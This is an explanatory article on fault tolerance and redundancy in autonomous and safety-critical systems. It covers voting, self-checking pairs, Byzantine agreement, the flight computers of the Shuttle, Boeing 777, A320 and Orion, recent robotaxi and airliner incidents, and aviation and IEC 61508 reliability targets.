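# Fault tolerance in autonomous systems: how much redundancy is enough and how it is quantified

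## What does it mean for an autonomous system to tolerate a fault?

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep doing its job, or to stop safely, after one of its parts fails. Engineers build it into flight controls, spacecraft and driverless cars, where nobody can replace a part mid-trip and a breakdown can kill. They achieve it mostly through redundancy, which means giving the system more ways to perform a function than it needs when everything works, such as three computers where one could do the job. The extra units add expense, weight and power consumption, and they can fail too. How much another unit improves safety depends on the type of fault the designer expects and on whether a person is ready to take over. An autonomous system operates with nobody at the controls, so it must handle faults itself.

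### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

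Suppose a driverless car's steering controller stores the angle of the steering wheel in hundredths of a degree, so that 2.00 degrees is held in memory as 200. A stray particle hits the chip and flips the bit worth 4,096, which is the fault. The memory now holds 4,296, or 42.96 degrees, and this wrong value is the error. The car is still driving straight. The failure occurs a few milliseconds later, when the controller reads the value and wrongly orders the steering motor to swing hard the other way to correct for a wheel turned 43 degrees.

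The chain often stops before its end. A fresh sensor reading may overwrite the bad number before the controller uses it, or a plausibility check may reject it because a steering wheel cannot turn 41 degrees in a hundredth of a second. Fault tolerance means finding the wrong state and repairing or outvoting it before it reaches the output.

The same chain repeats at the level of the whole car. There, the controller's failure is a fault in one component, and a second controller may still keep the car in its lane. Whether an engineer calls the event a fault or a failure therefore depends on where she draws the system's boundary.

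### Random and systematic faults

The flipped bit is a random hardware fault, meaning a physical breakdown or upset that strikes one unit at an unpredictable time. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, ties random hardware failures to wear, defining them as the result of "degradation mechanisms in the hardware" (quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, called that wording incomplete and gave the example of a few stray photons that change a bit in memory. The objection matters in practice because transient faults like this one occur many times more often than permanent ones, according to experimental data reported in Rushby's *Critical System Properties* (1993).

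A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design, software or training. Every copy of the unit has it, and it causes an error whenever its trigger occurs. Suppose the steering controller's software stores the steering wheel angle in hundredths of a degree as a 16-bit signed number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The software works on every ordinary road, but when a tight parking turn takes the wheel past 327.67 degrees, the number wraps round, and an angle of 328 degrees is stored as minus 327.36.

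Suppose the car has three identical controllers and a voter that passes on the majority value. If a particle corrupts one controller's memory, the other two outvote it. In the parking turn, however, all three compute minus 327.36 at the same instant, and the voter passes on the wrong value, as it would with thirty controllers. Avižienis and colleagues explain that using identical channels assumes that hardware components fail independently. Design faults that recur reliably call for channels with separate designs instead. Software faults that appear only under a rare coincidence of timing and load are a partial exception, because returning to an earlier state and running the same program again often gets past them.

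Real incidents can mix the two. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet pitched nose-down without a command. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an index of US accident investigations. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred during a switchover between flight-control computers. Airbus (2025) then announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

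Radiation is a standard example of a random cause, but only one pairing of computer and software version was vulnerable, according to the Airbus alert reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. In the worst case, the fault could have moved the elevator far enough to overload the airframe. Every aircraft with that pairing shared the weakness, about 6,000 jets according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). The fix was a different version of the computer, because another copy of the same version would have had the same weakness. Airbus attributes the incident to solar radiation, while the US investigators list the software design only as a possible contributing factor.

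### Forms of redundancy

The best-known form of redundancy runs several units at once on the same task and compares their outputs. In triple modular redundancy (TMR), three units take a majority vote, so if one produces a wrong steering angle, the other two outvote it. Standby redundancy keeps a spare in reserve and switches to it when the working unit fails. This saves power, but the system must first detect the failure, and the switch takes time and can itself fail.

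A single computer can have redundancy built in. It can repeat a calculation and compare the answers, which takes extra time instead of extra hardware. This detects a temporary fault, but not a broken circuit that gives the same wrong answer each time. Error-correcting codes store a few extra bits computed from the data, so that a mismatch shows which bit has changed. A common code for computer memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. This code would have restored the steering angle to 200 before the controller read it.

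A system can also estimate a lost measurement from other sensors. If a car's steering sensor fails, the system can estimate the front wheels' angle from its motion sensors, though less precisely and only while the car is moving. In a gentle turn, the angle is roughly Lr/v radians, where L is the distance between the axles, r is the rate at which the car is turning and v is its speed. With L at 2.8 metres, r at 0.1 radians per second and v at 14 metres per second, the angle is 0.02 radians, a little over one degree.

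All these methods can hide a loss of redundancy. If a voter masks a failed unit without reporting it, the output stays correct, but the system enters the next fault with two working units instead of the three the designer counted on. Avižienis and colleagues warn of this loss, and practical designs guard against it by reporting disagreements as well as masking them.

### Failure rates and independence

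Nobody can predict when a given chip will fail, but the rate across many chips can be steady enough to calculate with. The failure rate, written λ (lambda), is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If λ stays the same whatever the unit's age, each hour multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor, and the probability that the unit still works after t hours is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

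When λt is small, the probability of failure is very nearly λt. Good electronic parts have such low failure rates that engineers measure them in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours.

The constant failure rate is a simplification. Lundteigen and Rausand note that it fits the useful life of a part, after early manufacturing defects have shown up and before wear sets in. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) treats it as a useful approximation.

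Suppose a flight computer has a failure rate of 10,000 FIT, or one failure in 100,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight λt is 0.0001, so the computer fails on about one flight in 10,000. If a second computer is added and either one can fly the aircraft, both must fail before control is lost. If their failures are independent, the probability of losing both is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one flight in 100 million, which is 10,000 times lower than with a single computer.

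That gain depends entirely on the two failures being statistically independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose the second computer fails in one of every hundred cases in which the first does, perhaps because both rely on the same cooling fan. The probability of losing both is then 0.0001 times 0.01, or one in a million, which is a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. If both computers share a systematic fault, whatever triggers it in the first also triggers it in the second, so the second computer provides no protection against that fault.

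Rushby holds that voting works only if faults are independent, or very nearly so. He finds this assumption reasonable for physical faults and more doubtful for software design. By 2001, Hitt and Mulcare judged in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* that failures of several channels from a single cause had replaced physical hardware faults as the main threat to safety-critical systems.

### Reliability, availability and safety

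R(t) measures reliability, the continuity of correct service. Availability is readiness for correct service, usually given as the share of time in which the system works. A flight computer that dropped out for one second in every hour would be available 99.97 per cent of the time, but it would be too unreliable to use because it would almost never complete a ten-hour flight without a failure. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A system can be safe without being available, as with a car that never leaves the garage.

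Availability and safety can conflict, as Avižienis and colleagues note, and they did on a large scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution". Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the cars stood still while they waited. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 vehicles.

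More than 1,500 cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes during the blackout, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Pausing for confirmation at a dark crossing is a sensible precaution for one car, but when hundreds of cars do it together, they endanger people outside them. A small remote staff can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at unrelated times, but the blackout made them all need it at once.

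Stopping can be the dangerous choice even for the people inside the vehicle. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and there were minor collisions but no injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

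These cases expose a weakness in one engineering definition of safety, which Hitt and Mulcare cite. It defines safety as the probability that a system's output is either correct or detectably wrong, so a car that detects a problem and stops in the fast lane has behaved safely. The definition works for a computer when the systems around it can respond properly to a detected error, but expressway traffic can't do this for a stopped car.

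### Failing safe, failing silent and staying operational

Designers specify how a system may fail as well as how often. In a fail-safe system, failures have, to an acceptable extent, only minor consequences. The classic example is a railway signal that turns red when it loses power. A fail-silent unit stops sending outputs when it detects an internal error. Silence may not be safe in itself, but it lets a backup take over without interference from the failed unit's wrong commands. A fail-operational system continues to perform its function after a stated number of faults.

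Which of these a function needs depends on what happens when it stops. In civil transport aircraft, according to Hitt and Mulcare, automatic landing in bad weather is typically single fail-operational, so it must survive any one component failure during a few critical minutes. Electronic flight control, needed from take-off to touchdown, is typically double fail-operational. Requirements can also differ for successive failures. As Rushby explains, "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe" requires full operation after each of the first two failures and only a safe state after the third. For example, an aircraft control surface might lock in its neutral position once its command signals no longer produce a clear majority.

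### With nobody to take over

In an ordinary car, power steering can be fail-silent because if the electronics shut down, the driver can still turn the wheel by hand, though it becomes heavy. The driver is in effect a second channel that works very differently from the first. Without a driver, the car needs equipment to detect the fault and choose a place to stop, and enough working steering, braking and power to get there.

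The time this takes affects how reliable the system must be. Hitt and Mulcare derive the reliability requirement from how critical a function is and how long the system is exposed to its loss. They add that a combat aircraft may need less reliability than an airliner because its crew can eject. In the earlier example of two independent computers at 10,000 FIT each, if one has just failed and a car needs ten seconds to reach the roadside, the chance that the second fails in that time is about one in 36 million. For an aircraft three hours from the nearest runway, the chance is about one in 33,000, roughly a thousand times greater. The aircraft may therefore need a third computer even if two are enough for the car.

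The ten-second figure depends on a safe place existing and the car being able to find it unaided. The industry calls this goal the minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that a driverless vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the standard that defines the term to set a minimum requirement for it. He writes that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify for the level of automation its maker claims. He also points out that a power cut that took down all wireless links would have left Waymo's cars with no remote help. A designer who counts on a remote operator as the backup therefore has to treat the wireless network as part of the system.

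## How do the classic designs keep working after a part fails?

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can be more reliable than any of its parts. His design replaced each signal wire with a bundle of wires and passed the bundle through layers of small voting elements. Each element was meant to output the majority value of its inputs but occasionally failed to. If these errors were rare enough and independent of one another, a large enough bundle could make the whole machine as reliable as required. Designers of aircraft and spacecraft apply the same idea to whole computers, with far fewer copies.

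### Majority voting

In triple modular redundancy, the majority vote hides one computer's wrong result before anyone finds the fault, so control continues without a pause. This matters because an unstable fighter aircraft can go out of control unless it gets correct commands every 40 to 100 milliseconds (Lala and Harper, *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, 1994).

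Bit-by-bit comparison works only if the computers start in the same state, get identical inputs and stay synchronized. If they sample their sensors at slightly different moments, their results differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the voter can take the middle of the three values instead. This is safe with one faulty computer because the middle value either comes from a healthy computer or lies between two healthy values (Butler, 2008, *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*).

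The middle value doesn't show which computer has failed, however. To identify it, the designer must set a limit on how far apart the results may be. A tight limit causes false alarms in fast manoeuvres, when results from working computers spread out, but a loose limit misses real faults. Lala and Harper report that the developers of the F-16 fighter's flight controls had considerable trouble choosing these limits.

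The voter can also fail. One remedy is to give each computer its own voter and take the final vote at the control surface. Several hydraulic channels, each controlled by a different computer, push on the same surface, and the working ones overpower the faulty one.

After one computer in a three-way vote fails, a disagreement between the remaining two doesn't show which is wrong. To survive another fault, the system needs either more computers from the start or a way to replace the failed one. Both require extra logic, which can contain mistakes of its own. Butler notes that most of the problems in flight tests of an experimental F-16 came from the logic that managed the redundancy.

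### Self-checking pairs

In a self-checking pair, two processors receive the same inputs and do the same work, and a comparator passes on their outputs only while they match. When they differ, the pair stops sending output and a second pair running alongside takes over, so there is no need to identify which processor failed. Lockheed's L-1011 airliner used this arrangement, called a dual-dual system, in the 1970s to land automatically in any visibility.

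When its two processors disagree, a self-checking pair sends no output, which the rest of the system can handle much more easily than wrong output. The system doesn't need to take a vote, and the software that manages the redundancy is simpler to write and check. But each fault takes a healthy processor out of service along with the broken one. To limit this loss, designers let a pair block a single bad output and keep running, and shut it down permanently only after several mismatches in a row.

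The comparison catches an error only when the two processors' outputs differ. If both run the steering software with the parking-turn mistake, they compute the same wrong angle and the comparator passes it. The comparator also can't catch faults that occur beyond it. For example, a transmitter that is stuck on can flood the shared data line and block the healthy pair, a failure called a "babbling idiot". Engineers guard against this with a bus guardian, a circuit that connects each transmitter to the line only during its assigned time slot. The guardian needs a time source separate from the pair's own clock, because otherwise one bad clock could cause the pair to transmit at the wrong moment and the guardian to let the message through.

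### Standby spares

When a system with a standby spare detects a failure, it disconnects the failed unit, connects the spare and gives the spare the current data, such as the vehicle's position and speed.

Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s, had two computers, one active and one backup. The active computer tested itself, and switching to the backup took up to 2.75 seconds (Sklaroff, 1976, *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*). A station in orbit can coast for that long. The Space Shuttle had to recover in under one second during ascent and landing, so its designers chose computers that all ran at once.

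A hot spare runs continuously alongside the active unit and already has the current data when it takes over, but it uses power and can fail just as the active unit can. A cold spare stays switched off, so it saves power and rarely fails while idle, but it takes longer to bring into service.

Detection is the weak step, because a computer that tests itself misses some of its own faults. Butler says built-in tests are typically required to detect about 98 per cent of possible faults, and the Shuttle's designers aimed for 96 per cent. A spare doesn't help if no test detects the fault. A watchdog timer can detect a computer that has locked up. The running program must keep resetting a countdown, and if the countdown reaches zero, the timer restarts the computer or hands control to a backup.

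The switch creates a risk of its own. Butler advises against letting one unit turn another off, because a fault in the shutdown circuit could remove a healthy unit. He prefers that the healthy units ignore a failed unit's outputs.

### When a faulty unit sends conflicting values

A simple vote assumes that a faulty unit sends the same wrong value to everyone. Engineers at the research institute SRI International discovered how important this assumption is while designing SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an aircraft computer for NASA. NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by having much less natural stability, so their safety would depend on the computer.

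*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a set of ordinary processors, typically three of which run each critical task. A processor can read the others' memories but write only to its own, so a broken one cannot overwrite the others' data. Before each round of calculation, every processor reads three copies of the previous results over separate data lines and uses the majority value. Software records the disagreements, identifies the failed unit and moves its tasks elsewhere.

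The processors also had to keep their clocks within about 50 microseconds of one another. Traditionally, three clocks compared times and each adopted the middle one. Suppose clock A runs slightly ahead of clock B, and clock C is faulty and emits a distorted pulse. Because their detectors differ slightly, A registers C's time as later than its own, while B registers it as earlier. Each healthy clock therefore registers its own time as the middle one and makes no correction. A and B drift apart until the system fails, although only C is faulty.

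Ordinary data can have the same problem. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of a faulty unit that puts a marginal signal on a wire, and some processors read the signal as 0 while others read it as 1. Connecting all the processors to the same wire therefore doesn't guarantee that they get the same value. The paper presents the problem as a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors, and engineers have called such faults Byzantine ever since.

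Three units cannot overcome even one Byzantine fault. Suppose unit C reads a sensor and sends the value to A and B, which then exchange what they received. A and B must end up with the same value, and if C is healthy, it must be the value that C sent. Now consider three cases:

- C is healthy and sends 1 to both, but B is faulty and reports to A that it received 2. A must use 1.
- C is healthy and sends 2 to both, but A is faulty and reports to B that it received 1. B must use 2.
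- C is faulty and sends 1 to A and 2 to B, which both report truthfully. A has the same messages as when B was faulty, so it uses 1. B has the same messages as when A was faulty, so it uses 2. The two healthy units now disagree.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that three processors cannot guarantee agreement when one is faulty, however many unsigned messages they exchange. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that engineers had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

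A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. Suppose C is faulty and sends 1 to A, 2 to B and 1 to D. After A, B and D exchange the values they received, each holds two 1s and one 2, so all three settle on 1. If C sends three different values, all three units hold the same set with no majority and use the same default. If C is healthy and D is faulty, A and B each hold the true value twice, once from C and once from the other, and outvote D's false report.

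In general, tolerating f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 units. Six units cannot tolerate two faults, because if they could, three computers could tolerate one, which is impossible. Each of the three computers would simulate two of the six units, so one failed computer would make at most two simulated units faulty, and the six-unit scheme would tolerate that. The same argument rules out 3f units for any f.

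Signed messages reduce the number of processors needed for agreement and a majority vote to 2f + 1. If C must attach to each value a code that no other unit can produce, A and B can show each other what C sent. When C signs 1 for A and 2 for B, both see contradictory values with C's signature, recognise that C is faulty and use the default. Lamport complains that engineers often reject this option because they associate it with expensive cryptography, although a much simpler code can guard against random faults.

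Besides extra units, agreement without signatures requires 2f + 1 separate paths between the units, f + 1 rounds of exchange and clocks that stay in step. The extra units need not be full computers. Draper Laboratory, an American research organisation, built a machine from three processors and three relay circuits of about 50 logic gates each. The relays have their own electrical isolation and count as separate units in the exchange.

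It is debatable whether Byzantine faults are common enough to justify designing for them. Lala and Harper, who worked at Draper, say that in their experience these faults are not rare. They also give a reason that doesn't depend on frequency. If one channel fails every 10,000 hours and the whole system may fail only once in a billion hours, no more than one channel fault in 100,000 may get past the defences. A designer who protects only against a list of expected faults has to prove that the list is that complete, while a Byzantine-tolerant design needs no list. The case for such a design is therefore strongest where the safety target is extreme. It covers only random hardware faults, because a software mistake shared by all the units defeats the system however many units it has.

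### Surviving two faults

The number of units needed for two faults depends on what the designer assumes about them.

| Design | Units needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with failed units removed | 4 | The second fault arrives after the system has removed the first failed unit. |
| Plain voting | 5 | Healthy units have the same inputs, and each faulty unit sends the same value to everyone. Both faults may be present at once. |
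| Byzantine agreement with signatures | 5 | Faulty units may send conflicting values but cannot forge or alter another unit's message. |
| Byzantine agreement without signatures | 7 | Faulty units may send anything to anyone. |
| Self-checking pairs | 3 pairs (6 processors) | Every faulty processor makes its pair go silent, and the two halves never make the same error together. |

Plain voting needs five units to tolerate two faults, so that three healthy units can outvote the two faulty ones. Four units are enough if the system removes the first failed unit before a second one fails, since the remaining three can then outvote the next faulty unit. If two of the four fail together, the vote can tie, as in Butler's example of a parachute release signal on which two healthy processors vote yes and two faulty ones vote no.

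The seven units for Byzantine agreement can be five full processors and two small relay circuits. The processors compute the result and vote on it, and the relays help ensure that the processors all start from the same inputs.

A system of self-checking pairs needs only one working pair. Two faults can shut down at most two pairs, so three pairs are enough to tolerate two faults. Tolerating f faults this way takes 2f + 2 processors, one more than plain voting. Pairs also fail more safely when there are more faults than the design can tolerate. A third fault in the last pair shuts it down, whereas three faulty units out of five can outvote the healthy ones with a wrong answer.

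### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle's designers had to use off-the-shelf computers with no internal redundancy. NASA required the avionics to remain fully capable after one failure and to bring the crew home after two. Four identical computers therefore ran the same flight-critical program in sync.

The Shuttle's redundant sensors were on separate data lines. One computer requested a reading and the other three listened, so all four worked from the same data. Each computer then sent its command to its own channel in a four-channel actuator, the hydraulic device that moved a control surface. The channels combined their forces, and the healthy ones overpowered a faulty one. If the pressure difference in a channel stayed too high for too long, the actuator bypassed that channel.

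The actuators masked wrong commands, so the computers had time to identify the source. Each computer added up its critical outputs over a cycle and sent the total to the others, which compared it with their own totals. A warning showed the crew which computer had failed. After two failures, the remaining pair relied on comparison and self-tests.

The Shuttle had four fully connected units, but it used the two-round exchange only for inputs its designers considered critical. Lala and Harper judge that it came very close to full Byzantine tolerance but did not meet the requirements.

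None of this protected against a mistake in the program that all four computers shared. When Sklaroff described the system in 1976, a fifth computer handled non-critical work. Concern about software errors and the complexity of the main system led NASA to make the fifth computer a backup. It had the same hardware but separately written software, which could do just enough to continue the ascent or return safely.

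The crew had to switch to the backup by hand because a single computer is more likely to fail than a group of four. If the backup could take over by itself, a fault might make it displace a healthy main system. The arrangement depended on astronauts noticing the problem and acting in time. Butler wrote in 2008 that no crew had ever needed the backup, so there is little evidence of how well the handover would have worked.

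### The Boeing 777

The 777, which entered service in 1995, was Boeing's first airliner with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy for all hardware resources, including the computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. If all three computers relied on one power supply, its failure would stop them all.

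Each of the three flight computers is a channel, and each contains three processors, called lanes. All three lanes calculate the same commands, but normally only one, the master, transmits. If a lane produces a wrong output, the other two mark it as failed, so a fault usually disables only one lane and the channel keeps working. The channels then compare their commands, and each passes on the middle value (Bartley, 2001, *Boeing B-777*).

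The design uses nine processors, more than it needs to tolerate two faults, partly for commercial reasons. The spare lanes let an airline postpone a repair until the aircraft reaches a suitable base. Yeh lists deferred maintenance among the new technologies chosen for the aircraft. According to Bartley, an airline may fly passengers for ten days with two failed lanes, provided they are in different channels, and for one day with a whole channel failed.

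The nine lanes use more than one type of processor, although Bartley calls them identical. Lala and Harper, writing while the aircraft was in development, list three types, made by Motorola, Intel and AMD, chosen so that a design mistake in one chip would not affect every lane. They also report plans to translate the program, written in the language Ada, with three different compilers.

Experts disagree about the value of using different chips. Hitt and Mulcare consider it risky to rely on a chip's design and cite an error in the arithmetic unit of a widely used microprocessor. Butler knew of no safety-critical system lost to a hardware design error, but of many lost to errors in application software. By Butler's account, different chips guard against the rarer danger. A mistake in what the program is meant to do could still affect all nine lanes.

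Simpler equipment provides the last protection. If all three flight computers fail, analogue electronics can carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and a mechanical link still controls the stabiliser trim and two spoilers (Norris, 1995, *Boeing's Seventh Wonder*).

Yeh later proposed a smaller arrangement in a patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (2005). Each of at least three computer channels has two lanes with different processors and compilers. An error in one type of processor makes the two lanes' outputs differ, so the channel can stop instead of sending a wrong command. Three channels form three self-checking pairs and use six processors instead of nine.

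### The Airbus A320

Airbus had already built its fly-by-wire controls around paired calculations. Each of the A320's main flight-control computers has a command half, which calculates the order to the control surface, and a monitor half, which calculates it separately and checks the result. Whereas Boeing's channels outvote a faulty one, an Airbus computer disconnects its outputs if its two halves differ by too much for too long, and another computer takes over. Control therefore has to pass cleanly from one computer to the next, and the JetBlue pitch-down of 2025 probably occurred during such a handover.

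The A320 has five flight control computers of two types, which differ in hardware and software, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Control Computer*. Two elevator and aileron computers normally control pitch and roll. Three spoiler and elevator computers operate the spoilers, the panels on top of the wing, and can take over pitch control. A design mistake confined to one type therefore leaves the other available.

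The different programs guard against software errors that inspection could not rule out. *Design for Validation*, a conference paper on flight-critical computers, quotes the head of avionics at Britain's aviation regulator, which had certified the A320. He admitted that the regulator could not fully verify that the software was free of errors and called this "a fact of life". Separate programs help only to the extent that their programmers make different mistakes, which needs to be tested by experiment.

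Differently written programs also make comparison harder. Two correct programs can give slightly different results, so the monitor has to allow a margin. The designer then has to trade off false alarms against missed faults, as with middle-value voting.

### Orion

Orion, the NASA capsule that carried four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026, has four flight computer modules. NASA's *Avionics and Software* explains that each module is internally redundant and continually checks that its operations match. When a hardware failure or radiation upset causes a mismatch, the module stops all its outputs. It then resets, gets the spacecraft's position and status from the other modules, and rejoins them within 22 seconds.

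This design suits a spacecraft that crosses the Van Allen belts, the zones of intense radiation around the Earth. Radiation upsets often leave the hardware undamaged, so permanently removing a module after each one would soon use up the redundancy. Sklaroff calculated that if two in three computer failures were temporary, the Shuttle would lose its whole set of computers 16 times as often without restoration as with continual restoration. The Shuttle's designers left restoration to the crew during quiet periods in orbit, because it would have been too complicated in the critical phases. An Orion module recovers by itself while the others keep firing the thrusters.

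Fail-silent designs also tolerate more faults with the same number of computers. If every faulty module reliably stops its own outputs, one healthy module is in principle enough to fly the spacecraft, so four could survive three simultaneous faults. Four ordinary computers that vote can reliably survive only one fault at a time.

That advantage disappears if one cause stops all four modules at once. Orion therefore carries a backup computer of a different type that runs separately developed software. The backup is mainly meant to keep the crew alive and get them home, and it can complete a re-entry or an orbit-changing engine burn without the main computers.

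## How dependable must the system be?

To judge whether a design is safe enough, engineers need a target for how often a given failure may happen. The number of units, such as the 777's nine processors or Orion's four flight computers and a backup, doesn't show this by itself. The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a failure that would destroy the aircraft may occur about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. That rate, 1 FIT, would be good for a single electronic part, but here it applies to the loss of a whole function.

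### One in a billion flight hours

The figure dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The British regulators concluded that a new aircraft's systems should together cause no more than one severe accident in ten million flight hours.

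Nobody could check a design against that total without analysing every system at once, which proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults produces it. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for large aircraft, gives the same derivation and states that the figure of one hundred was assumed "arbitrarily".

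"Catastrophic" means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe conditions are allowed to occur more often. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ per hour for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ per hour for a "major" one, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload.

In words, a catastrophic condition must be so unlikely that it is not expected to occur during the combined life of all aircraft of the type. Suppose a fleet of 2,000 aircraft flies 60,000 hours each, or 120 million hours in all. A condition at the 10⁻⁹ limit would then have about a 12 per cent chance of ever occurring, but if all hundred conditions were at the limit, the fleet could expect 12 catastrophes. The total is therefore acceptable only if most conditions are much rarer than the limit. The FAA has kept the figures because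 aircraft designed with them and the accompanying qualitative rules have had an acceptable safety record. It does not treat them as goals for the accident rate.

### Why the number is not enough

The most important of those qualitative rules is that no single failure may be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. If a jammed valve would bring down the aircraft, the design is unacceptable even if the manufacturer calculates that the valve will jam only once in ten billion hours, which is ten times better than the numerical limit.

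As a narrow exception, the FAA may accept a single point of failure if the physics makes that failure so implausible that it would never happen. A clean service record doesn't prove this. *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the JAA, the European body that preceded EASA, warns that service experience may be extensive but "can never be enough".

One reason for the rule is that failure data are rough. The 61508 Association notes that rates for similar components often vary by a factor of three either side of the norm, depending on where they are installed. If two components both fail three times as often as expected, the chance of losing both is nine times the calculated figure. An error this large could matter, because the FAA accepts a result as "on the order of" the 10⁻⁹ limit only up to about three times that limit. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. The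 manufacturer must establish this separately by looking for fires, leaks, maintenance errors and other events that could affect several channels. The calculation excludes software mistakes. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many remain after testing, so regulators control them by requiring a rigorous development process.

FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, also limits designs in which one undetected failure leaves the aircraft a single failure away from catastrophe. In an example from the FAA's guidance, a part fails four times in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so just before a check there is a 0.4 per cent chance that it has failed unnoticed. The second failure needed for a catastrophe has a one in four million chance of happening on a 2.5-hour flight, so the chance of both is one in a billion.

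That meets the overall limit, but the design still does not comply because the chance of the hidden failure exceeds the permitted 0.1 per cent. Checking the part every 250 hours would reduce it to that limit. Even then, for this kind of weakness, EASA requires the manufacturer to show that adding more redundancy would be impractical.

All these categories assume a crew. A failure may count as major rather than catastrophic because pilots can handle it. Manufacturers may rely on the crew to take actions that need no exceptional skill, though the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. An aircraft without a pilot cannot depend on such actions, so the same failure can fall into a more severe category and require a backup that a piloted aircraft would not need.

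### Integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and each lower level allows ten times more. Besides meeting the failure limit, according to a guide from the equipment maker ABB, a design must meet limits on its architecture and show "systematic capability", meaning that its developers worked rigorously enough to avoid design mistakes.

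The architectural limits depend on two quantities. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults the hardware can have and still perform the safety function. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either safe or detected:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) ÷ (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU).

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD the rate of dangerous failures that the system detects, and λ_DU the rate of dangerous failures that it misses. For complex components such as microprocessors, a summary by the instrument maker PR electronics gives these maximum levels:

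| Safe failure fraction | No fault tolerated | One fault tolerated | Two faults tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose a controller has 500 FIT of safe failures, 450 FIT of detected dangerous failures and 50 FIT of undetected dangerous failures. Its safe failure fraction is 95 per cent, so under this table it can reach SIL 2 on its own. To reach SIL 3, the designer can either add a second controller or improve the self-tests until only 10 FIT of dangerous failures go undetected.

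But a designer can raise the fraction without making the controller safer. Adding parts with 4,000 FIT of safe failures raises it to 99 per cent, which qualifies the controller for SIL 3, but the controller still has 50 FIT of undetected dangerous failures and now fails more often overall. The standard's alternative method, Route 2H, uses reliability data from the field instead of the fraction and sets a minimum fault tolerance for each level, such as one fault for SIL 3 and two for SIL 4.

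A detected failure also counts as harmless in the fraction, which makes sense when a plant can close a valve and stop the process. For an aircraft in flight or a car on an expressway, detection helps only if another channel can take over.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its replacement. The voting draft of the hardware part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the tables of maximum levels and adds requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions.

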